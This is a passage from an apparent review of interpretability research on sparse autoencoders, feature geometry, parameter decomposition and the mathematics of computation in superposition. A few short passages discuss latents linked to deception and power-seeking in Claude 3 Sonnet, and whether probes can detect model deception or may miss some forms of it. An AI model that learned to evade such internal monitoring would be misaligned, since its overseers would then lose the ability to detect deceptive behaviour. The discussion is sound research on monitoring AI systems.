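They had chosen this latent because it was easy to test, so they also compared ordinary latents with neurons. One author rated 412 samples of activity from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which, on a scale that went up to 14. The samples covered the whole range of activation strength. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant the rater could not even form a hypothesis. The gap is too wide to attribute to chance, though the scores reflect one person's judgement.

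To estimate how much of the layer the dictionary captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and compared the resulting increase in the model's loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. With 4,096 latents, the increase was 21 per cent as large, so they describe the dictionary as recovering 79 per cent of the loss. With 131,072 latents, it recovered 94.5 per cent. They regard these figures as overestimates, because a model with a layer set to zero is a very poor baseline. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP layer.

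### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether the method would scale from a one-layer model to a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The method was almost the same as before, except that they let the decoder directions vary in length and multiplied each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction in the sparsity penalty.

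| Dictionary width | Dead latents | Live latents, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The last column follows from the other two. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, so a few of the "dead" latents may have represented something very rare. In each dictionary, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Anthropic did not publish the size of the model, so outsiders cannot tell how many times wider than the residual stream these dictionaries were.

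Many latents stood for things more abstract than a script. One latent in the largest dictionary responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also responded to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others responded to the same idea in several languages, or to both insecure code and discussions of security flaws. For each of four selected latents, Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well about 1,000 activations fit the proposed meaning, and it rated the strong activations as highly consistent. Templeton and colleagues chose these four because they were easy to interpret, and did not claim they were typical.

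"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reported latents related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned against reading much into their existence, since a model can represent lying without lying. Elhage and colleagues had drawn the same distinction in 2022. The dictionaries left up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained, so they could not support a claim about every feature related to deception.

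The training loss fell steadily as Templeton and colleagues used more computation, roughly following a power law, so they could plan larger dictionaries much as AI companies plan larger models.

### Interpretable directions and the wider network's neurons

These results are strong evidence that language models have interpretable directions that are not neurons, and that at least some of these directions affect the output. It is harder to establish whether the directions are the neurons of the wider network. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

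Bricken and colleagues had some evidence that the latents were more than an accident of one training run. They trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start and gave it its own dictionary. The median latent in the first dictionary had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that features have some existence beyond individual models. But both models had learned from the same text, so the two dictionaries could agree because they had found the same patterns in it.

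To separate the model's contribution from the data's, they shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and they could make little sense of the others. Human ratings were higher for the latents from the trained model. But the median automated score for predicting activations was higher for the shuffled model, because a latent that responds to one token is very easy to describe. A high automated score is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the model has learned.

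Interpretability does not show that a dictionary needs to be overcomplete, either. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer latents than the layer has dimensions were just as interpretable as wide ones, although the narrow ones reconstructed the activations less accurately. When they varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no point that stood out as the right balance, which they saw as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

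The number of latents for a given topic also depended on the dictionary's width. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, at a width of 512 and three at 4,096. If the literal reading is right, the list of latents should eventually stop changing as dictionaries grow. An SAE also recovers only the values in one layer, while the wider network would have connections between its neurons. Researchers later turned to transcoders for this reason. These are wide sparse networks trained to compute an MLP layer's output from its input.

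## The view that features are a convenient description

Dictionaries of latents could be useful even if there is no wider network to recover. Bricken and colleagues allowed for this when they left open whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features".

Someone who treats features as a convenient description can accept most of the experimental results on sparse autoencoders. They do not accept the literal reading's claim that a model has a single list of features of its own, which a good enough dictionary would match.

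### What makes a decomposition good

Bricken and colleagues gave three criteria for a dictionary that helps people interpret a model:

1. Researchers can describe the inputs on which each latent is active, and the description holds up on varied data, including inputs designed to test it.
2. Researchers can describe how changing a latent's value affects later layers, and this agrees with their description of the inputs.
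3. The latents account for a significant portion of what the layer does, as measured by the model's loss.

With such a dictionary, researchers could monitor a model for a particular latent, change its behaviour predictably, or show that the model used a certain property of the input to produce an output.

These criteria can be met even if no wider network exists. They depend partly on what people can understand, and people might not be able to understand the neurons of a wider network. They require a dictionary to explain only a significant portion of the layer's function, whereas the literal reading requires it to explain everything except noise. More than one dictionary can also meet them.

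*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) gives an example of how two dictionaries could both meet the criteria. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using one direction for each of three colours and one for each of three shapes. A dictionary with six latents describes a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, so it needs only one latent, "blue square". Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, and all their latents are easy to interpret.

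The usual training method would favour the nine latents. If all directions have length one and the colour directions are perpendicular to the shape directions, the six-latent dictionary needs two activations of 1 for each object, which gives an L1 penalty of 2λ. The nine-latent dictionary needs only one activation of √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.4λ. This preference comes entirely from the sparsity penalty, since we assumed that the model represents six features.

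### Descriptions at different resolutions

If features are a convenient description, dictionaries of different widths are like maps at different scales. The six latents suit a researcher studying how the model handles colour in general, while the nine suit one studying whether it treats red triangles specially, perhaps because they appear on warning signs.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of several widths and concluded that no single width yields canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided further. They advise researchers to try several widths and keep whichever works best for the task, such as detecting a property or changing a model's behaviour, but they have no rule for predicting which width suits which task. They studied only two language models, with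 no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet, and they remain uncertain whether canonical units exist. A model may therefore still have its own list of features, and SAEs may be the wrong tool for finding it.

If width is a choice of resolution, a wider dictionary isn't necessarily better. Smith notes, following Leo Gao of OpenAI, that an extremely wide dictionary could have one latent for every activation in its training data. It would reconstruct each activation from a single latent, but researchers would learn nothing from it about how the model handles new inputs. On the literal reading, the right width is the number of features the model has, while on the descriptive reading it depends on what the researcher wants to do.

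The training text also affects the description. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) discusses a finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats have them. The paper calls this dependence undesirable in a method that people hoped would find the fundamental units of a network's computation. The dependence is weaker evidence against the literal reading, because an SAE gains little from a latent for something that hardly ever occurs in its training text.

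### The weak and strong hypotheses

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which collects the views of researchers from many organisations, leaves unresolved whether the superposition hypothesis is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful". Sharkey and colleagues suggest that if it is merely useful, there may be better ways than sparse dictionaries to divide a network into parts, though they add that even confused concepts can be useful. They also define understanding in partly practical terms, saying that someone understands how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

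Smith's essay separates claims that researchers often run together. Smith's weak hypothesis is that networks represent some or many features as directions, and the strong hypothesis is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. If the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity are both true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Smith calls this combination the strong feature hypothesis. The 2022 definition of a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and Smith argues that this definition presupposes something like the strong feature hypothesis.

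Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one probably false. Finding many interpretable directions shows that such directions exist, but it is poor evidence that the model contains nothing else. He also thinks SAEs can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false, and that they probably need only the weak hypothesis and superposition.

The strong hypothesis could also be true without monosemanticity. A program that repeats a procedure may keep a counter of the repetitions. If a model had a direction for such a counter, the direction would have a precise role in the computation but no obvious connection to the input or output. Researchers who interpret latents by reading the texts that activate them would probably miss it.

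While studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, Smith found several latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But many of them seemed to represent something narrower when judged by the examples across the whole dataset that activated them most strongly. Smith thinks a latent's meaning is its use in the network, which may differ between contexts. If so, the best label for a latent depends partly on which computation the researcher is trying to explain.

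Smith's main objection to the strong hypothesis comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can represent something tacitly, through its complex behaviour, without any part that stands for it. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a deep search found that it led to better positions on average. Some features of a position may be readable inside the program, but the program need not represent the reason for the move anywhere. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like this inside a language model, and uses the example only to show that tacit representation is possible.

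Another of Dennett's ideas supports the descriptive reading more directly. Someone can predict a calculator's answers by supposing that it represents the rules of arithmetic, even if its circuits work quite differently. Similarly, a dictionary of features could help predict a network's behavior even if the network doesn't compute with those features.

The success of SAEs gives the literal reading some support. Work on toy models suggested that a search for sparse codes would find meaningful directions, and it did. Latents such as the one for Arabic script also affected the model's output as their interpretations predicted, which would be surprising if latents were unrelated to how the model works. But the weak hypothesis explains these results equally well, so a defender of the descriptive reading can accept that many individual latents correspond to real parts of the computation. Examples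 of individual latents don't support the literal reading's further claim that these parts make up one complete list.

In a later review of his essay, Smith writes that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". He now thinks that one of the essay's arguments was probably always enough to refute any version of the strong feature hypothesis that includes monosemanticity. If we explain how a model understands a concept by pointing to a feature, we still have to explain how the feature understands it. The argument has less force against the strong hypothesis alone, since a direction can be a variable in a computation without understanding anything. Smith calls a version that leaves open what the directions mean more defensible, though he still doubts it. He also reports his impression that belief in the strong feature hypothesis has become much less common, and that people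 now value SAEs mainly as an approximation and a tool for exploration.

### Six levels of claim

Deciding between the readings requires knowing what a given experiment can establish. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature.

| Level | What a researcher must show |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from the activation better than a stated baseline that ignores the activation. |
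| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy. |
| 3. Identification | A method recovers the feature directions themselves from activations, apart from their order, sign and scale. |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation. |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the claimed pathway. |
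| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | An account in terms of features predicts the effects of changes that nobody used in fitting it, both inside the model and in its behaviour. |

Evidence for one level does not automatically support the levels before it. In the coloured-shapes example, both dictionaries achieve perfect functional substitution, but only the one with six latents identifies the model's directions. Shi and colleagues also warn that a substitute can preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing its computation.

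Bricken and colleagues' criteria mostly concern levels 1, 4 and 5. Describing when a latent is active links it to a property that the activations represent (level 1). Measuring the loss after replacing the activations with their reconstruction tests level 4, and changing a latent's value tests level 5. None of the criteria tests identification.

High scores on standard evaluations do not establish identification either. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who constrained SAEs to keep their directions close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. The result is also a problem for the descriptive reading, because it suggests that learning the directions added little to the usefulness these evaluations measure.

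The literal reading requires identification for the whole list of features. It also requires mechanistic faithfulness, because on this reading the narrow network carries out the wide network's computation. On the descriptive reading, there may be no uniquely correct list to identify, and which other levels matter depends on the use. For example, detecting a property requires level 2, and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations) requires level 5.

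The two readings differ least at level 6. If a dictionary correctly predicted the effects of many new changes to a model, there would be little reason to call it merely convenient. The remaining disagreement would be over whether a different dictionary could make the same predictions.

### Whether a useful description is enough

The main objection to settling for a useful description is that it cannot support claims about all of a model's features. The safety argument of Elhage and colleagues depends on such claims to rule out harmful features that nobody has listed. Choosing a dictionary by task makes the problem worse, because a researcher can choose a width to detect a known danger but not an unforeseen one.

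This objection shows what people would lose if the descriptive reading were right, but that loss is not evidence against the reading. Smith accepts the loss and argues that cataloguing features can ensure safety only if a model represents everything explicitly and in terms people can understand. Bacteria behave as if they were trying to maximise their reproductive success, without representing that goal anywhere. If a model pursued a goal in a similar way, even a complete dictionary would have no latent for it.

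Smith replies that many uses of interpretability need only examples, not guarantees about the whole model. A researcher looking for signs of worrying behaviour can learn something from finding one latent that tracks it. In a later comment, Smith doubts that a supervised probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations, needs a general theory of how states such as deception correspond to a model's internal structure. Steering needs evidence only about the latents the researcher changes. Finding hypotheses needs even less, because the researcher can test each one separately. Shi and colleagues also conclude that recovered features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings.

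Researchers have found a direction associated with refusing requests, but Smith warns against assuming that every state of interest has one. If deception takes several unrelated forms inside a model, a detector could perform well on known examples and miss other forms.

It is also uncertain how useful dictionaries are in practice. Sharkey and colleagues cite one success by Kantamneni and colleagues, who found a single latent that identified grammatically acceptable sentences more accurately than a dataset's official labels. More often, no small set of latents captures the concept a researcher needs. The DeepMind interpretability team, which includes Smith, published an update titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

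A defender of the literal reading can explain such failures by saying that the SAE has found the model's own concepts, which differ from the researcher's. The descriptive reading does not allow this defence, because it judges a dictionary by its usefulness, and one that does not help with the task is a poor description for that purpose.

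## The view that the true units are not sparse single directions

The third reading is that sparse dictionaries split a trained network into the wrong units. Proponents of one version still look for the units in the activations, but hold that some features fill a plane or follow a curve. Proponents of the other look for the units in the weights.

### Days of the week on a circle

Anyone can rewrite a feature with two coordinates as two features with one coordinate each, so claiming that some features need several dimensions requires a test for when that split is artificial. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) propose one in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, its coordinates fall into two groups that vary independently or are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude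 might vary independently, and dog breeds might have one coordinate each, with only one active at a time. A feature with no such split is irreducible.

Real activations may not meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. They look for the rotation at which one coordinate carries the least information about the other, and for the narrow band that contains the most points. A circle can't be split in either way, because at any rotation a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to two values, and no narrow band contains most of the points.

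To search for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by the similarity of their decoder directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one group, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century in two others. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 for irreducibility. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret, and could not tell whether their method had missed some or whether few exist.

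They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a circle in the activations does not guarantee that the model can calculate with it.

For Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to the matching point on a circle. They moved that point to the position of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle to compute its answer, the answer should change to match the new day. In the early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Intervening on the plane they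 had found through the SAE latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it was slightly less effective than using the fitted circle, but it also worked at layer 6, where the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

These tests show that a plane encodes the day of the week. They do not establish whether the plane holds one two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional features with overlapping directions, because switching the Monday feature off and the Thursday feature on would also move the point from Monday to Thursday.

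### Seven states or a continuous ring

Points between the days could help decide the question. If a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday stood for late Monday, a list of seven directions would miss something the model represents. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

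Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the change in the model's output. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. These insensitive regions also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. Moving the activation at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response, which may explain why earlier work had found a continuous effect.

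The gaps between the days did not seem to represent the time of day either. Gupta and colleagues used sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days, and 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays. Within the plane, the time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as the time did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day hardly affected the model's predicted hour for a train's departure. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them.

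This weakens the best-known example of a curved feature. The literal reading would predict something close to these seven discrete states, each varying in strength along a spoke, if there were seven mutually exclusive features, but it would not predict their orderly arrangement.

A quantity with many values may be better described by a curve than by a set of single directions. Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that a language model represents a running count of characters along a curved path in activation space. The position on the path gives the count, so nearby counts have similar activations. Describing this with one direction per count would produce a long list of latents that omits their most important property, their order.

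Sparse dictionaries nevertheless tend to produce such lists, and a simple calculation (not from a paper) shows why. Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius 1, and the latents point to evenly spaced positions on it. A point in a latent's direction requires a total activation of 1. A point halfway between two neighboring latents requires both, and their activations add up to 1/cos φ, where φ is half the angle between them. This total is 2 with three latents, 1.035 with twelve and 1.004 with thirty-six. The sparsity penalty grows with the total, so adding latents always lowers the penalty a little, even though two coordinates would describe the circle completely.

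Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches the same conclusion for dictionaries in general. In the limit of a very wide dictionary, each direction in which data points lie gets its own latent. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) report that dictionaries cover curves this way in practice, with many latents that each respond to a short stretch of the curve. A dictionary can therefore be full of interpretable latents even when the model represents a curve. Engels and colleagues could find their circles in SAEs only by grouping latents, and they question whether individual latents are the right units for explaining a model's computation.

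### What the arrangement of directions carries

Jake Mendel argued in 2024 that the arrangement of feature directions carries information that the superposition hypothesis does not predict. The hypothesis requires that the directions overlap little enough for a later layer to read the features. If the features for the seven days of the week share a plane and only one is active at a time, swapping the directions for Tuesday and Friday would make them no harder to store or read, yet the models put the days in calendar order. A list of the features and their meanings would not include this order.

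In the toy models that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2022, features that rarely occur together tended to share the same small group of dimensions. That might explain why the days of the week share a plane, but not their order. Elhage and colleagues thought the field was still far from a full theory of how features are arranged when they differ in frequency or depend on one another.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) defend the view that the true units are single directions. They trained small networks to compress lists of words that appear together in internet text, with each word treated as a one-dimensional feature that is either present or absent. Because related words tend to appear together, the networks arranged them in clusters by meaning and in cycles, much like those in language models.

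For example, suppose each of the twelve months is a one-dimensional feature, with a correlation of 0.5 with the months before and after it and none with the others. The best linear compression keeps the directions of greatest variance, called principal components. For these correlations, component k has a variance proportional to 1 + cos(30°k), which is 2 for k = 0 and 1.87 for the pair at k = 1. The k = 0 component weights all months equally. The other two weight month j by cos(30°j) and sin(30°j), so the twelve feature directions form a circle in calendar order in their plane. Engels and colleagues also usually found their circles in the second and third principal components, while the first acted as a measure of intensity.

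If the small network keeps only these three dimensions, the directions for neighbouring months have a cosine similarity of 0.91. On the 2022 account, this much overlap should cause severe interference. But neighbouring months often appear together, so when one adds to the other's readout, the added signal is often correct.

The reply shows that a circle alone is poor evidence for a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues test points after any compression, so a set of one-dimensional features that the network has compressed into a plane could also pass their tests. But the reply also concedes part of Mendel's argument, because the arrangement follows from correlations in the data, and a list of features leaves those correlations out.

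The remaining disagreement is about what later layers do with the circle. If they add two days by turning the point through an angle, the circle is a unit of the computation, however it arose. If they treat each day as a separate case, seven directions describe the computation well enough. For weekdays, the patching results show that the angle determines the answer, but the step-like responses suggest that later layers treat each day separately.

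This version denies the second of the picture's five claims, that each feature has one direction. Engels and colleagues keep most of the others. In their revised hypothesis, an activation is still a sum of many sparse features with nearly perpendicular subspaces, but some of the subspaces have more than one dimension. Mendel's argument also challenges the fourth claim, because overlap between directions is not just noise if its pattern carries information.

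### Units in the weights

Activations are the results of a network's computation, and the weights and non-linear functions do the computing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore divide up the weights, in an approach called parameter decomposition. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for components, which are vectors of the same length, with four properties:

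1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. Only a few of them are necessary to compute the output on any one input.
3. One can remove the unnecessary ones in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

The third property, that any of the unnecessary components can be left in without changing the output, helps rule out decompositions unrelated to how the network computes. Without it, one could invent a separate component for every input, fitted to give the right output on that input, and put the rest of the weights into a final component. The input-specific components would form a lookup table. This decomposition lacks the third property because the unnecessary components, if left in, would interfere with one another and spoil the output. The property also prevents components that cancel out from being counted as unnecessary.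 If one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing but removing one does, so both count as necessary.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and their collaborators developed the approach in three steps. The attribution-based method of Braun and colleagues (2025) used attributions, which are estimates of how much each component influences the output. Its components were full-sized weight vectors, so each took as much memory as the model itself. The stochastic method of Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix W separately:

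W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ.

Each term uᵢvᵢᵀ is a subcomponent that reads the activation along the direction vᵢ and writes its result along uᵢ. Training keeps the remainder Δ small. A second network predicts the importance gᵢ of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. The method multiplies subcomponent i by gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ, where rᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and trains the altered model to match the original model's output. This multiplier is always 1 for a subcomponent with an importance of 1, but can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for one with an importance of 0.

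Random choices rarely find the most damaging combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried this kind of training on a language model, they could find values of rᵢ that made its predictions worse than random guessing. Their 2026 method adds an adversary that searches for such values during training. It also penalizes subcomponents that are necessary very often, so that a subcomponent with two unrelated functions tends to split into two.

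This version of the view drops the wider network described in the fifth claim. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so a network can still hold mechanisms in superposition, but every mechanism is a piece of the network's own weights. This version also replaces the first claim's list of features with a list of components. It keeps sparsity, since few components should be necessary at once, and it partly keeps single directions, since every subcomponent reads one direction and writes one. Grouping subcomponents can produce mechanisms with several dimensions, though Bushnaq and colleagues rarely grouped them in their analyses.

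### A small language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices, all except those that convert tokens to vectors and back, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 remained in use after training, and on average 205 were needed at each position in the text.

Many subcomponents had roles that were easy to describe. One pair in the second attention layer makes the model attend to recent tokens. The pair spans several attention heads, the parallel units usually treated as the parts of an attention layer, and removing one of the two weakened attention to recent tokens. In an automated test of whether the inputs for each subcomponent or latent have something in common, subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders.

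Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. At every size, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were live, meaning active at least once in a million tokens. The number of live transcoder latents, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to dictionary width. If a network has a definite number of parts, a good method should find about the same number however many subcomponents it starts with.

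The number of subcomponents can be stable even when the subcomponents themselves are not. Across training runs with different random starts, the subcomponents' write directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with their closest match. The figure was 0.81 for single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way, but slightly below 0.48 for transcoders trained, like the subcomponents, to match the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions.

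The low agreement may also weaken Bushnaq and colleagues' evidence that their method does not split its units. They found that only 2.7 per cent of subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, against 57 per cent of latents in a similar comparison of transcoders. But a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the 2.7 per cent figure may be low because many subcomponents had no match at all.

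The decomposition also loses some of the model's performance. Keeping only the subcomponents with any predicted importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The network that predicts importance is far larger than the model under study. Its published dimensions imply about 400 million weights in its main layers, so explaining an input relies heavily on computation that the list of subcomponents does not include.

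The third property holds only approximately, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can change the predictions a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by letting an adversary adjust those subcomponents and measuring the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions, which is zero when the two match. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps.

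Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness should not be required. Suppose 1,000 idle mechanisms each add a random error of 0.01 or −0.01 to an output. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.3, but an adversary who removes only the negative ones raises the total to about 5. To limit the exploitation of such accidents, the test made the adversary use the same settings on all 128 passages in a batch. The failure at 320 steps occurred under this restriction, so accidental noise on single inputs is unlikely to explain all of it. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much greater robustness is achievable, but do not know how much a faithful decomposition needs.

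## Can a narrow network carry out a wide network's computation?

Parameter decomposition doesn't use a wider network, but the fifth claim of the 2022 picture is that a trained network carries out a wider network's computation as well as storing its values. Whether this is possible is partly a mathematical question. To store a feature, a layer only has to keep its value readable, but computing a new feature requires weights that combine the right inputs, and a network has a limited number of weights.

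### How much width storage needs

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. They are linearly accessible if each feature has a fixed vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value to within a small error. The paper is about how many dimensions a layer needs for n features when up to k of them are active at once.

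If a linear readout has to work for every combination of k active features out of n, a width of about k² log n is enough. Two random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m. In the worst case, the false signals from k active features all have the same sign and add up to k/√m, so m has to grow with k² to keep the total small. The log n factor allows for pairs of directions that overlap more than is typical. Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement of directions needs much less width, even if the readout vectors differ from the feature directions. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout doesn't help much either. This is compatible with the benefit of storing two features in one dimension with a ReLU, because that benefit was an average over inputs. The readouts still failed when both features were active.

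Compressed sensing's sparse solvers need a width of only about k log(n/k). One layer of a network cannot run such a solver, but it may not need to, because a model can tolerate some misreadings. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that for any one set of k active features, a linear readout works with high probability at a width m of about k log n. The false signals typically have mixed signs and largely cancel, so their total is closer to √(k/m) than to k/√m.

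For a million features, the three expressions give the following widths, leaving out constant factors and the effect of the permitted error.

| Readout | Width grows as | 10 active features | 100 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse solver, every combination | k log(n/k) | 115 | 920 |
| Linear, one given combination with high probability | k log n | 140 | 1,400 |
| Linear, every combination | k² log n | 1,400 | 140,000 |

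On these figures, a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions could store a million features with 100 active at once, if occasional misreadings are acceptable. In all three cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width if the number active at once stays fixed.

### Many ANDs on few neurons

Computation in superposition means computing more non-linear functions than a layer has neurons. Theorists usually study the logical AND, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A language model plausibly needs many ANDs. To recall what Marie Curie discovered, for example, it has to respond to "Marie" and "Curie" together. One neuron can compute an AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons.

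Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a way to share the neurons. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of its features are active. They read the AND of a pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each feature connects to each neuron with probability 1/20. On average, 25 neurons are connected to both features in a pair. If both features are active and nothing else is, all of these neurons output 1, and so does the readout. If only one of them is active, together with an unrelated third feature, about one in twenty of these neurons is also connected to the third feature and outputs 1. The readout is then about 0.05 when it should be 0. Some pairs will have larger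 errors by chance, but this layer approximates the ANDs of all 499,500 pairs with 10,000 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues prove that one layer can compute all pairwise ANDs of n features to any fixed accuracy, on every sufficiently sparse input, with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log n. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly as √n, though the paper's abstract gives a larger figure, n^(2/3). These results apply as n becomes very large, and the reduction in neurons may be small at realistic sizes. The proof for inputs that are not in superposition uses a number of neurons proportional to the eighth power of log n, which Shi and colleagues calculate is about 25 billion for a million features. A million features form 500 billion pairs, so using a separate neuron for each pair would take about 20 times as many neurons, ignoring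 constant factors.

A deep network also has to stop small errors from growing from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues add layers that round approximate values back towards 0 or 1. They argue that, with these layers, a network of width m can imitate a logical circuit of width about m^1.5, ignoring logarithms, on nearly all permitted inputs. Shi and colleagues note that this argument is a proof sketch. The result comes close to the fifth claim, since a narrow network carries out a wider circuit's computation over many layers. But it covers only circuits in which each gate has at most two inputs and few gates are active at any step.

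### A limit set by the number of weights

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bound on the size of a network that computes in superposition. They consider a network design that can compute any ordered list of q different ANDs, given suitable weights. Reordering the list gives a different task, so there are at least q! tasks. Each task needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(q!) bits, which grows as q log q. The bound still grows as q log q if the network may fail on a fixed fraction, below half, of a suitable set of test inputs.

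For q = 1 million ANDs, log₂(q!) is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that takes about 2.3 million weights, or one square matrix for a layer of about 1,520 neurons. With a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the width must be at least of order √(q log q). Storing the q answers needs a width that grows only as log q when few are active at once. A layer can therefore store a number of features exponential in its width, but the number it can compute by freely chosen rules grows at most roughly as the square of its width.

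Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that nearly reach this limit, with about √q log q neurons. For features that take part in few ANDs, they assign each AND a random set of neurons and send both of its inputs to those neurons. These networks make no errors, so they can be chained to any depth. But the basic construction allows only two active inputs, and extending it to k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor that includes 2ᵏ, which is over a thousand for ten active inputs.

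The all-pairs network of Hänni and colleagues uses fewer neurons than this lower bound without contradicting it. As Shi and colleagues point out, the bound applies to a design that must be able to perform any task in a large family, and a network for one particular task can be much smaller. Computing every pair in a fixed order is a single task, and the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

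### Packing small networks into a large one

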